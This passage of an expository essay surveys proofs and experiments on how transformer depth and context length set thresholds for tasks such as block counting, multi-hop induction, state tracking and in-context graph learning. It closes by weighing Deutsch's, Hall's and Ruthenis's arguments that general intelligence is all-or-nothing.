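| Blocks | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 22 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 11 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 37 | 100 |
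| 7 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 49 |

In each row, the score reaches 100 percent at exactly the depth the theory predicts. Shallower networks often get some strings right, and they get more right as they approach that depth, so the cutoff is sharp only for getting every string right.

The proof removes layers one at a time. Suppose that a transformer with k layers could recognize k + 1 blocks. Among long enough strings, there is always a large group for which every comparison of counts in the first layer gives the same result. The first layer contributes nothing for those strings, so a network with one layer fewer would do just as well. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a single layer, which can compare counts but cannot detect the order of the letters. It would give the same output for some strings with different numbers of blocks, which contradicts the assumption. Making the network wider doesn't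 help, because the proof can always use longer strings.

The theorem covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision, except inside attention. Its basic version applies to networks that receive no information about each token's position. Yang and colleagues proved the same kind of hierarchy for three common ways of marking positions, using a different set of strings.

### When a missing layer costs a great deal of width

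In many tasks a shallower network can succeed, but only if it is much wider. In August, Safran (2026) proved an extreme case in *Every Layer Counts* for ReLU networks, which are simpler than transformers. They have no attention, and each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

Safran's theorem applies to every depth k from two upward and any number of inputs d from two upward. In each case there is a function that a network with k + 1 layers can compute exactly with at most a constant times d⁴ units in a layer. A network with k layers has an average squared error of at least 1/24 unless its width exceeds

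2^d / (2d(k − 1))

units. The function's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a network that ignored its input and always answered one half would have an error of 1/12. The shallower network therefore removes at most half of that error. With 100 inputs and k = 2, it would need about 6 × 10²⁷ units to do better.

The extra layer makes this possible by folding the space of inputs, so that one simple function appears in 2^d separate small regions. Each unit in the first layer of a shallower network can draw only one flat boundary through that space, and the regions are arranged so that no boundary crosses more than d of them. Unless that layer is enormous, its boundaries miss most of the regions. In the regions they miss, the first layer does nothing the second couldn't do alone, so the network is effectively one layer shallower. The argument can then repeat, as in the proof about blocks.

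This result has limited practical importance because the inputs lie at a distance from zero that grows exponentially with d³, and for 100 inputs d³ is already a million. If the inputs are rescaled to an ordinary range, the function has to rise and fall exponentially steeply instead. Safran explains that this is hard to avoid because Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that a similar result at ordinary scales, when the shallower networks in the comparison have at least four layers, would solve long-standing problems about the limits of circuits. Safran did prove an exponential gap between three and four layers at an ordinary scale, but only for networks that have to match the function exactly at every input.

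*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a trade-off between layers and parameters for the kind of transformer that language models use. The task is a series of look-ups, each of which depends on the previous result. For example, one list might give an employee's department, a second the department's building and a third the building's address. For L look-ups, a transformer with L + 1 layers needs very few parameters, and their number grows only as a power of the logarithm of the prompt's length. With L layers, the number has to grow as a power of the length itself.

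The order of the lists makes the task hard. The list for the last look-up comes first in the prompt, and each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the tokens in that list can't use the results of the other look-ups. If tokens could use information from the whole prompt, about log L layers would be enough.

The theorem describes what happens as prompts grow without limit, and it rules nothing out at realistic lengths. It guarantees failure only if the product of the number of heads, the size of each head and the number of bits per number is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt and L is the number of layers. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, which every real network exceeds.

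### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

A network doesn't always need a separate layer for each step in a series. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a chain of induction steps called k-hop induction. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the previous a is followed by b. The most recent b before that one is followed by c, so two jumps lead to c.

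Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can follow k jumps with log₂ k + 2 layers, rounding the logarithm down, so it doesn't need a separate layer for each jump. Once every token has located the end of its own jump, the next layer can join two jumps into one, the layer after that can join two double jumps, and so on. The researchers then trained transformers with two to six layers on chains of up to 16 jumps. With four layers, the transformers could follow up to 4 jumps, with five up to 8, and with six up to 16.

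The same trick works for tracking a changing situation, such as where each of five cups is as someone shuffles them. One method is to update the positions after every move. A faster method is to combine each pair of consecutive moves into a single move, handling all the pairs at the same time. Repeating this reduces 1,024 moves to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to one.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers can decide whether a string belongs to any given regular language, meaning a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. For a string of n symbols, 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. They proved a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two vertices in a network. For n vertices, 2 × log₂ n + 18 layers are enough, because a transformer can find all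 the paths of length one, then two, then four, and so on.

A fixed number of layers is therefore enough up to some input size. Merrill and Sabharwal give these figures:

| Layers | Length of string | Vertices in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 symbols | 2.1 billion |

The given depth is enough for inputs of these sizes, but a network might handle larger ones in some other way. The figures for strings are slightly too high because they skip the rounding. The formula in the formal result gives about 55 and 220,000. The figures for graphs account only for depth, but the method also needs a token for every pair of vertices and a blank token for every set of three, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices. For 2.1 billion vertices it would need about 10²⁸ tokens, so context length would limit an 80-layer network long before depth did.

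Merrill and Sabharwal argue that no fixed number of layers is enough for strings of unlimited length. They also show that widening a fixed-depth network would help only if the width grew faster than any power of the input's length.

To compare depth and width in practice, they trained transformers to combine long sequences of shuffles of five objects, and recorded how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95 percent accurate. According to the trends they fitted, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 stayed this accurate for about 23 shuffles. Quadrupling the depth to 24 layers raises this to about 310, while doubling the width to 1,024 raises it only to about 30. Either change gives a network with about 75 million parameters by the usual formula, so on this task two networks of the same size can differ tenfold in how many shuffles they can combine accurately.

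Depth can even increase without adding parameters. One of the transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal constructed repeats the same block of 8 layers and then applies 9 final layers. It repeats the block ten times for a string of 1,024 symbols, for a total depth of 89, and twenty times for a string of a million, for a depth of 169. The added depth lets it handle longer strings, but it has the parameters of only 17 layers in both cases.

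Width is a better substitute for depth on other tasks. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues found in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (2025) that a constant number of layers can solve many graph problems if the width grows in proportion to the number of vertices. For example, a transformer this wide needs only two layers of attention to tell whether a graph forms one large ring or two rings of half the size, because all the graph's links fit into the list of numbers for a single token. In some of their experiments, wide, shallow networks were as accurate as deep ones and much faster.

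These results assume that the feedforward part of each layer can compute any function of a token's numbers. Much of the step-by-step work may then happen there without counting as depth, which helps to explain the contrast with Merrill and Sabharwal. For some tasks, though, depth is a poor substitute for width. Yehudai and colleagues proved that a narrow transformer may need a depth that grows as a power of the number of vertices, far faster than its logarithm, to find pairs of vertices linked in both directions. Their proof assumes that each token lists the links of one vertex.

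### What is proved and what is assumed

When a paper describes a network that can do a task, the description itself is the proof. Proving that no network of a certain depth can do it is much harder, and some of the impossibility results assume conjectures that nobody has proved:

| Claimed limit | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| k layers cannot recognize k + 1 blocks (Yang and colleagues) | None |
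| k layers need exponential width for some functions (Safran) | None |
| L layers need many more parameters for L look-ups (Chen and colleagues) | None |
| k jumps need a depth proportional to log k (Sanford and colleagues) | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture |
| Fixed depth cannot track shuffles of unlimited length (Merrill and Sabharwal) | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Fixed depth cannot decide whether a path exists in graphs of any size (Merrill and Sabharwal) | A similar conjecture about TC⁰ |

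The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is about many computers that each have limited memory and exchange messages in rounds. It holds that they need a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of a ring's size to distinguish that ring from two rings half as large. Yehudai and colleagues still treated it as a conjecture in 2025.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using a reasonable number of gates. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with simpler gates can solve if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking shuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ if the two classes differ.

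Most experts believe that the complexity classes differ, but *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still has to assume a version of this, and nobody seems to have proved or refuted it by early December. If someone proved that the classes are the same, the argument that fixed-depth transformers can't track state would fail, but the results from trained networks would be unaffected.

Such conjectures can turn out to be false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, but none of the limits in the table depend on it.

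Limits on what circuits can compute remain very hard to prove. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a possible advance within a long proof by an OpenAI model. According to the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, one step shows that checking a list of n items for duplicates takes a circuit with slightly more than a constant times n gates, whereas earlier bounds for comparable problems were only proportional to n. Researchers have not yet fully checked that step. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require showing that fixed-depth circuits for some problem in NC¹ need more gates than any power of n.

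### A cutoff at every depth

The results that need no assumptions are alone enough to refute the tolerance premise for some precisely defined abilities. For every k, k layers can't recognize k + 1 blocks, but adding one more layer makes it possible.

But every depth has such a cutoff, so no one cutoff can mark the start of general intelligence. Someone might propose 93 layers, the depth of Kimi K3, because a shallower transformer can't recognize 93 blocks. They would then have to explain why general intelligence doesn't also require recognizing 94 blocks, which takes another layer. Counting blocks is also a strange test of intelligence, since a program of a few lines can count any number of them.

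Adding a second layer to a one-layer standard transformer changes how the network works and gives it a general method of learning from the prompt. But a two-layer transformer with induction heads is still far from able to solve a broad range of problems. The second layer may be necessary for general intelligence in networks of this design, but it is not sufficient.

The benefit of an extra layer depends on the task. It lets a network handle one more block in the strings of a's and b's, and twice as many jumps in k-hop induction. In the trend Merrill and Sabharwal fitted for shuffles, it lengthens the sequence a network can follow by about 16 percent. Many tasks with exact minimum depths could still add up to a smooth rise in overall ability, as could mechanisms learned one by one.

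### What a network can express and what it learns

All of these results show that a network could perform a task with suitable parameter values, but training might not find those values. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) make this point about their own theorems in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. They note that transformers are hard to train on tasks like tracking state, so the theorem that transformers can recognize regular languages gives too optimistic a picture of what they learn.

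In the experiments on blocks, for example, ten layers are in theory enough for strings with twelve blocks, but the trained ten-layer networks got only 62 percent of them right. Extra layers sometimes made the results slightly worse. For nine blocks, accuracy was 99 percent with eight layers and 93 percent with ten.

In other cases, training came close to the theoretical limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks needed about 4.8 more layers each time the sequence of shuffles doubled in length, compared with 4 in their construction that needed the fewest. But the researchers trained several networks of each shape and used only the best, so a typical network may have done worse. Sanford and colleagues looked inside their trained networks and found steps similar to those in their proof.

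The objection only affects claims about what networks can do. If no parameter values would allow a network to perform a task, training can't find any, so a proved minimum depth applies to trained networks too, although they may need more layers than that. But the minimum applies only to perfect performance. Five-layer networks can't handle every string with eight blocks, yet the ones that Yang and colleagues trained still got 75 percent of their test strings right.

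It is also uncertain how much these tasks reveal about language models. Each network was trained on a single artificial task or a family of closely related ones, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text, which may rarely require it to use its layers in this way. Yang and colleagues suggest finding real problems with the same structure and testing how well language models handle them.

### More steps without more layers

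A network's depth limits what it can compute in a single pass, but a model that writes out a chain of thought makes many passes. In Chen and colleagues' task, a one-layer transformer can make all L look-ups if it writes down each result, whereas an L-layer transformer needs many more parameters to make them all in one pass.

For some tasks, written steps can replace added layers, but less efficiently. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of limited size needs about k written tokens to make k jumps, so 16 jumps take about 16 tokens, whereas a six-layer transformer can make them in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length doesn't extend a transformer's abilities beyond TC⁰, whereas the same growth in depth is enough to track shuffles. But a model can write a longer chain when a problem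 requires one, while its depth is usually fixed before training.

Brösamle and Eckstein proved that a transformer with realistic attention and rounding can carry out any computation of up to t steps if its depth and width grow with the logarithm of t. Squaring the number of steps would therefore only about double the depth and width required. A network of fixed size still has a limit on how long a chain it can follow correctly, but that limit rises very quickly as layers are added.

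They also tested what networks learn by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles. The transformers imitated a standard search, which tries a digit, works out the consequences and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. Networks that wrote out the whole search failed once it exceeded a certain length. Larger networks handled longer searches, as the theory suggested, but using 32 bits instead of 16 for each number in their calculations made almost no difference.

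Networks of the same small size reliably solved very hard puzzles when they could periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the depth and width this method requires depend on how much information the computation has to keep at once, not on how many steps it takes. The experiment shows that a network with too few layers to solve a problem in one pass can learn to solve it over many passes. Because the networks' training included examples of the search, the experiment didn't test whether a model would discover such a method by itself.

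## What a longer context makes possible

A model that works through a problem in writing can only build on text it can still read, so its context length limits it no matter how many layers it has. A longer context also gives a model more to learn from before it answers. Researchers have reported a sudden change as the context grew, too, in a network whose parameters stayed the same.

### A walk through a hidden grid

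Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. A program then moved through the grid, always to a horizontal or vertical neighbor, and recorded each word it reached. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, was given only the resulting list and had to continue it. Any neighbor of the last word was a valid continuation, so the researchers measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigned to those neighbors.

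They also looked at the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model, averaged over the last 50 tokens. To measure how well these lists reflected the grid, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = Σ A(i, j) × (distance between the lists for words i and j)²

A(i, j) is 1 if the two words are neighbors on the grid and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low when neighboring words have similar lists.

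As the context grew, the energy fell, and a two-dimensional plot of the words' lists came to look like the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual circle from Monday to Sunday remained the most prominent pattern, and the new order appeared only in less prominent dimensions. The model still learned to use the new order to make predictions.

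Accuracy rose in two phases, very slowly at first and then much more steeply. Park and colleagues plotted accuracy against context length on a logarithmic scale, fitted a straight line to each phase, and took the point where the lines met as the critical amount of context. The slope of the fitted curve changes suddenly at that point, but accuracy doesn't jump.

The critical amount of context also depends on the graph. It grew as a power of the grid's size, so each doubling of the grid multiplied the context required by a constant factor. Park and colleagues suggest that the bend comes when the links seen so far join most of the words into one connected piece. They call this analogy loose, because testing it properly would take graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100.

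### Copying and mapping

A model could do well on this task just by looking back for the current word and repeating a word that followed it. Park and colleagues compared Llama's accuracy with two simple versions of this strategy. In one, the model succeeds as soon as the current word has appeared once before. With n words in the graph and l tokens of context, the chance of that is about

1 − ((n − 1) / n)^l

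In the other, the word must have appeared twice. For a ring of 50 words, the formulas give these accuracies:

| Tokens of context | One earlier appearance needed | Two needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 200 | 98% | 91% |

Neither curve matched Llama's slow start and later bend. The researchers also shifted the model's internal numbers for the last word to another word's place on the map. After this shift, the model's top prediction on the grid was a neighbor of the new place 68 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the shift.

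This excludes two copying rules, but copying can work in other ways. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) pointed out that induction heads could solve the task, because every word that followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbor of "apple". Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. When Arditi switched off the 32 that behave most like induction heads, accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 40 percent. Switching off the 32 that most strongly pass on the previous token reduced it to 30 percent, while switching off 32 randomly chosen others left it at about 85 percent.

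The map could then be a by-product of copying. Attention heads that pass on the previous token mix each word's numbers with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbor on the grid in a walk. Arditi gave 16 words random numbers, added to each the average of its neighbors' numbers, and got a clear grid in a single step. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, where these heads are active from the start.

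In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Ransome erased the three dimensions that held most of the map to test whether the model uses it. Accuracy fell from 89 to 70 percent, while erasing three random dimensions had no such effect. Switching off the 32 main copying heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent, and erasing the map as well reduced it to 20 percent, barely above chance. The model therefore seems to use the map to make its predictions, although it relies mostly on copying heads.

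Two other experiments suggest a mixture. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested Google's Gemma 2 on a grid of 36 words. Its predictions hardly improved when the exact five-word test walk had appeared earlier in the context, so it was not relying only on copying whole stretches, though it may have seen the individual pairs of neighbors before. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words. Llama kept two separate maps, whereas the researchers would expect copying alone to produce a single blended map. They conclude that the model copies from the context and infers the structure at the same time.

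### Maps that models struggle to use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters could use such a map for anything else. The models reliably continued a walk when the continuation came immediately after it. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, although their internal maps were just as good.

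In a second test, the prompt gave the walk and then pairs of words that were, for example, two steps apart in the same direction. It ended with a new word, and the model had to complete the pair. Even on a 4 × 4 grid, the models were right only about 40 percent of the time. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the maps largely inert, meaning that researchers can find them inside the model but the model hardly uses them for a new task.

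Chain of thought helped only partly. Versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025, did better than the smaller models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models tested with explicit coordinates solved the task almost perfectly.

These results are a reason to qualify any claim that the change in the first experiment was understanding. A person who understands the layout of a town can use it to answer a new question, such as what is two blocks north of the bakery. The models had enough information to answer such questions, and some of it influenced their next-word predictions, but they mostly couldn't use it for anything else. The rise in accuracy shows when they became good at one use of the layout.

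However, worked examples in the context can make the maps more useful. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 examples before the problem, each with its own walk, arrangement of words and answers. This improved nine models' predictions, even when the examples came from graphs of a different shape. The map of the final grid became no clearer, but it moved to a different part of the model's internal space, and erasing it now harmed the predictions more. Matsutani and colleagues still describe the model's use of the map as partial, and attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts such as ruling out wrong candidates.

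The number of tokens is therefore only a rough guide to what a context offers. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, showed this mathematically for a simplified transformer that estimates a formula from examples in its prompt. If the examples resemble one another but the final question is unrelated to them, l examples are worth only

l × (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

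independent ones. Here ρ is the amount of noise, and k is 1 for independent examples and larger for similar ones. With ρ = 1 and k = 3, a prompt with 1,000 examples works like one with 500.

### A window works like memory

How much could a model do with a longer context if it used all of it perfectly? Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved an exact answer. They considered transformers whose parameters don't increase in number or precision as the input gets longer. Such a transformer can write a chain of thought of any length, but each new token depends only on the latest s(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input and s(n) is at least n. Their theorem is

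WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that these transformers can solve with a window proportional to s(n), and the right side is the set that a computer can solve with memory proportional to s(n). Li and Wang proved that the two sets are the same by showing that each kind of machine can imitate the other.

A computer can easily imitate the transformer by storing the latest s(n) tokens, computing the next one, adding it and deleting the oldest. The network's size is fixed, so the memory required grows only in proportion to the length of the window.

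The transformer imitates a computer in three steps:

1. Any program can run on a machine whose only memory is a queue of symbols. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front, looks up what to do in a fixed table of rules and adds a symbol at the back. Symbols that don't need to change simply go around again.
2. A full context window works like such a queue, because each new token pushes out the oldest one.
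3. Each token records one symbol and the current state of the machine. Attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest, and the feedforward part applies the rule that produces the next token.

A single transformer with one layer and one attention head can be built to carry out any computation that fits in its window, if the prompt includes a description of the program. For a longer window, only the numbers that mark each token's position have to change, and they follow an explicit formula. Whether real systems count as universal in this sense is a separate question.

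The imitation is slow because a program that takes t steps and uses s units of memory requires on the order of t × s tokens. A million steps with 1,000 units could take about a billion tokens. Li and Wang also chose the parameters by hand instead of training the network.

The window can still be much shorter than the computation, whereas earlier proofs had suggested that it must hold every step. A program searching for a solution to Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, may have to try an enormous number of moves, but it needs only a modest amount of memory. Li and Wang also cite a 2025 proof by Ryan Williams that memory of about √(t log t) is enough for any computation of t steps. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion steps would need only about 6 million units of memory.

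### No window length is the last that matters

A longer window gives a model more memory, which allows it to solve more problems. In 1965, Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved the space hierarchy theorem. If one amount of memory grows substantially faster than another as inputs get longer, some problems can be solved with the larger amount but not with the smaller. This holds for all ordinary rates of growth, such as n, n² and n³, where n is the length of the input.

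The proof constructs a problem that no program with the smaller amount of memory can solve. The input is the text of such a program, and the task is to give the opposite of the answer that the program gives when it reads its own text. A computer with more memory can run the program and reverse its answer. It can also detect when the program will never finish, because a program that runs forever in limited memory must eventually return to an earlier state. A program with the smaller amount of memory can't solve the problem because, when given its own text, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

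Together with Li and Wang's result, this means a window that grows as n² lets transformers of fixed size solve some problems that no such transformer can solve with a window proportional to n. A window that grows as n³ allows still more, and, as with depth, the thresholds continue without end.

These theorems describe how the window grows with the input, so they don't single out any fixed length, such as a million tokens. Constant factors don't matter in them either. A window of 2n tokens counts the same as one of n, so the theorems don't imply that one more token makes a difference.

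A window of fixed length can hold only a finite number of different texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, making the window one token longer multiplies that number by 100,000, but it remains finite. A model with such a window that always picks the most probable next token must therefore eventually stop or repeat itself.

### Advertised and usable context

The theorem assumes that a transformer can use every token in its window, but real models often can't. The advertised context length is the number of tokens a model accepts, and the usable length is the number it can handle while still doing a task well. The advertised figure also includes room for the answer. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up at most 922,000.

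Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. They gave each model an overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to 1 million. The second score was 24.3 percent lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 8.5 percent, while the score of a version of GLM-4.7 that didn't write out its reasoning fell 60.5 percent.

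The longer-range score includes the shorter inputs, so it probably understates the decline at the greatest lengths. But when a test input was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle of the input, so part of the average loss comes from missing text rather than poor use of the remaining text.

Usable length also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving information fell from 85 to 50 when the range extended to 1 million tokens, yet the model still scored 98 for learning from labeled examples. A long window doesn't guarantee good performance even on average. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), MiniMax-Text-01, which has an advertised window of 4 million tokens, scored lower overall than most models limited to 128,000.

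Newer models have nearly closed the gap on some tests, including OpenAI's eight-needle test, in which a model has to tell apart eight similar items hidden in a long text. Simon Willison reports on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million. But good retrieval doesn't guarantee that a model will use a long context well in other tasks. Across the 26 models that Huang and colleagues tested, retrieval scores on the eight-needle test at 128,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.07 with scores for understanding code.

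### Notes, searches and summaries

Window length is an even poorer guide to what a whole system can take into account, because the software around a model can store text outside the window and bring it back. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. Earlier models summarized their work when the window filled up, and each summary could leave out details, such as why an attempted fix had failed. With Astra, Codex can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

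Li and Wang's limit, in its original form, no longer applies to such a system, because it assumes that each new token depends only on the text in the window. A model with notes can also draw on what it wrote long before. If it can read and rewrite the notes reliably, its memory is the window plus the notes, much as a computer's memory includes its disk as well as the small store inside its processor. The number of tokens in the window is then a poor guide to the longest computation the system could carry out.

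Rearranging the text can also help a model use the same window better. In *Trace as State* (2026), models read a long text a second time with their own earlier reasoning placed before it. This usually worked better than putting the reasoning after the text, probably because each token in a transformer can use only what comes earlier. In one task, models had to use a long list of links in a graph to find which points led directly to a given point. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on this task rose from 46.5 to 91.3 out of 100, with no change to its parameters.

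Window length still matters with these methods. A summary may omit a fact that later turns out to matter, and a search works only if the model can specify what to look for. Some tasks also require comparing every part of a text with every other part. Suppose a model with a window of 1 million tokens has to find contradictions in an archive of 10 million. It could divide the archive into 20 pieces of 500,000 tokens and read them two at a time, but covering every pair would take 190 readings, and it could still miss a contradiction that involves three pieces. A window of 10 million tokens would let it read the whole archive at once, if it could make effective use of a window that long.

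## The claim that general intelligence is all-or-nothing

Each threshold that researchers have proved for depth or context applies to one kind of task, and a slightly harder task always has its own threshold. Some writers believe that a single threshold covers all tasks. In their view, a system either has the capacity to come to understand anything or lacks it, much as a machine either can run every program or can't. If they are right, general intelligence has a sharp cutoff and is a difference in kind.

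### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch gave this idea its best-known form in a 2011 book. He collected cases in which a small change let a limited system cover everything in its domain, and called each one a "jump to universality".

Number systems are one example. The largest Roman numeral is M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms or a new symbol, and larger numbers need still more symbols. In the place-value system from India, a digit's value depends on its position, so ten digits are enough to write any whole number.

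Charles Babbage's work in the nineteenth century is another example. He designed the Difference Engine to print mathematical tables using cogs, some of which an operator had to set before each table. Babbage realized that punched cards could set those cogs instead. He then saw that the machine would gain a new kind of ability if it could also punch cards for its own later use and choose which card to read next. It could then do algebra, play chess and carry out any other computation. He called the improved design the Analytical Engine.

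Both of these sharp jumps come from a new rule or a new part. Extra Roman symbols would extend the range of numbers without making it unlimited, and a Difference Engine with ten times as many cogs would still only have printed tables. The examples are good evidence that a small change of design can remove a limit on what a system can do, but they don't show that adding more of the same can. Applying them to the size of neural networks requires showing that a larger network gains something like Babbage's cards. It could, because training can build new mechanisms, as it did in the network that learned to add by rotating angles.

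Deutsch thinks that humans are the product of such a jump. He calls people universal explainers, able to explain anything that has an explanation. He allows that related attributes, such as consciousness, might have their own thresholds. But they all seem to have arrived together in humans, and he knows of no good argument for separating them, so he tentatively assumes that they always occur together. He therefore expects artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a jump from something much less powerful. He admits that this is a guess, and it is based on only one species.

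Deutsch argued more fully that human understanding has no limit when he replied to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch said that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper did before them. If we lack anything else, he argued, part of the world has no explanation, and believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural. He made a similar point about machines in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other, so human brains can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory. He also denied that developers could reach generality by giving programs more and more fixed functions.

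Critics answer that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. A small child could learn to apply the rules of logic to strings of symbols, and so could in principle work through any computation without knowing what it was about. Deutsch can accept this, because he thinks explaining takes more than computing. But then the fact that brains are universal computers doesn't prove that they are universal explainers.

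In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether learning has a universal level, at which a program could keep improving itself without limit. One argument against such a level is that every known animal has a ceiling on what it can learn, and humans may just have a higher one. Another is that a fast learner needs strong built-in assumptions, which restrict what it can learn. Hall gave more weight to the example of the scientific community, which seems to have no upper limit even though each scientist does, and concluded that a universal level exists.

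However, he suspected that the average person falls just below the threshold, and that crossing it might take an IQ of about 140, roughly what he thought a research scientist needs. That would put the threshold in the middle of a range where ability varies smoothly, so two people with almost the same score could differ in kind. Cutoffs like this make the heap argument's premise attractive. Deutsch, by contrast, thinks everyone is above the threshold.

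### New abstractions or stored ones

Ruthenis (2023) applied the idea to language models in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which holds that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between". The essay is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If generality arrives all at once, methods that keep earlier systems safe may fail on the first general one, and developers may not get a second try.

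The model for this claim is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A system either has this ability or lacks it. Ruthenis argues that human thought is universal in a similar way because people keep forming new abstractions. A chess player sees a long series of moves as a strategy, and an economist sees a mass of traders as a market. Each new level of abstraction has its own rules, and people learn them even when they have little to do with the rules of the level below.

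A general intelligence must be able to form a new abstraction and use it at once. If you had forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably easily beat a machine that moves at random. You might play some practice games in your head, but you would also see from the rules that the center square is a good place to start. In Ruthenis's view, animals mostly have to learn from the results of what they do, whereas people can plan with a concept they have never tried out.

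Language models, on this account, do something else. Given that vulpnftj = −1, a model can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although it has almost certainly never seen a variable with that name. Ruthenis suggests that training has built a module with a slot for the name of a variable and another for its value, and that the model only fills them in. Such modules form a tree, in which each level is more abstract than the one below:

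1. Learn the name of a variable.
2. Solve an arithmetic equation.
3. Solve an equation of any type.
4. Reason mathematically.

Other trees cover philosophy, physics and literary analysis. A model can combine and fill in these modules in so many ways that it can respond sensibly to almost any prompt. But only training can add a module, so between training runs the model has a great deal of what psychologists call crystallized intelligence (stored knowledge and skill) and no fluid intelligence (the ability to handle new types of problems).

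Ruthenis concedes that a model that can write in a hundred programming languages can perhaps write in any language. If there are only so many different types of problem, a large enough tree would cover them all and amount to full general intelligence, though this might be an extremely inefficient way to get there. The heap argument would then apply again, because a developer could turn a narrow system into a general one by adding modules, none of which made much difference. The all-or-nothing claim would therefore be about how a system works, not how many problems it can solve. By Legg and Hutter's definition, which is based only on what an agent achieves, a system with a complete tree would be just as intelligent as one that builds its own abstractions.

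The commenter cfoster0 doubted that any such binary property was left to find. People once thought that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art required some core of generality, and in each case engineers managed without one. Ruthenis replied that without true generality, the world would be full of things we couldn't make sense of. We might see octopuses carry out long series of actions that clearly helped them, and never be able to work out why. In fact, people can always model an animal's behavior, even when the animal is better than they are at a task.

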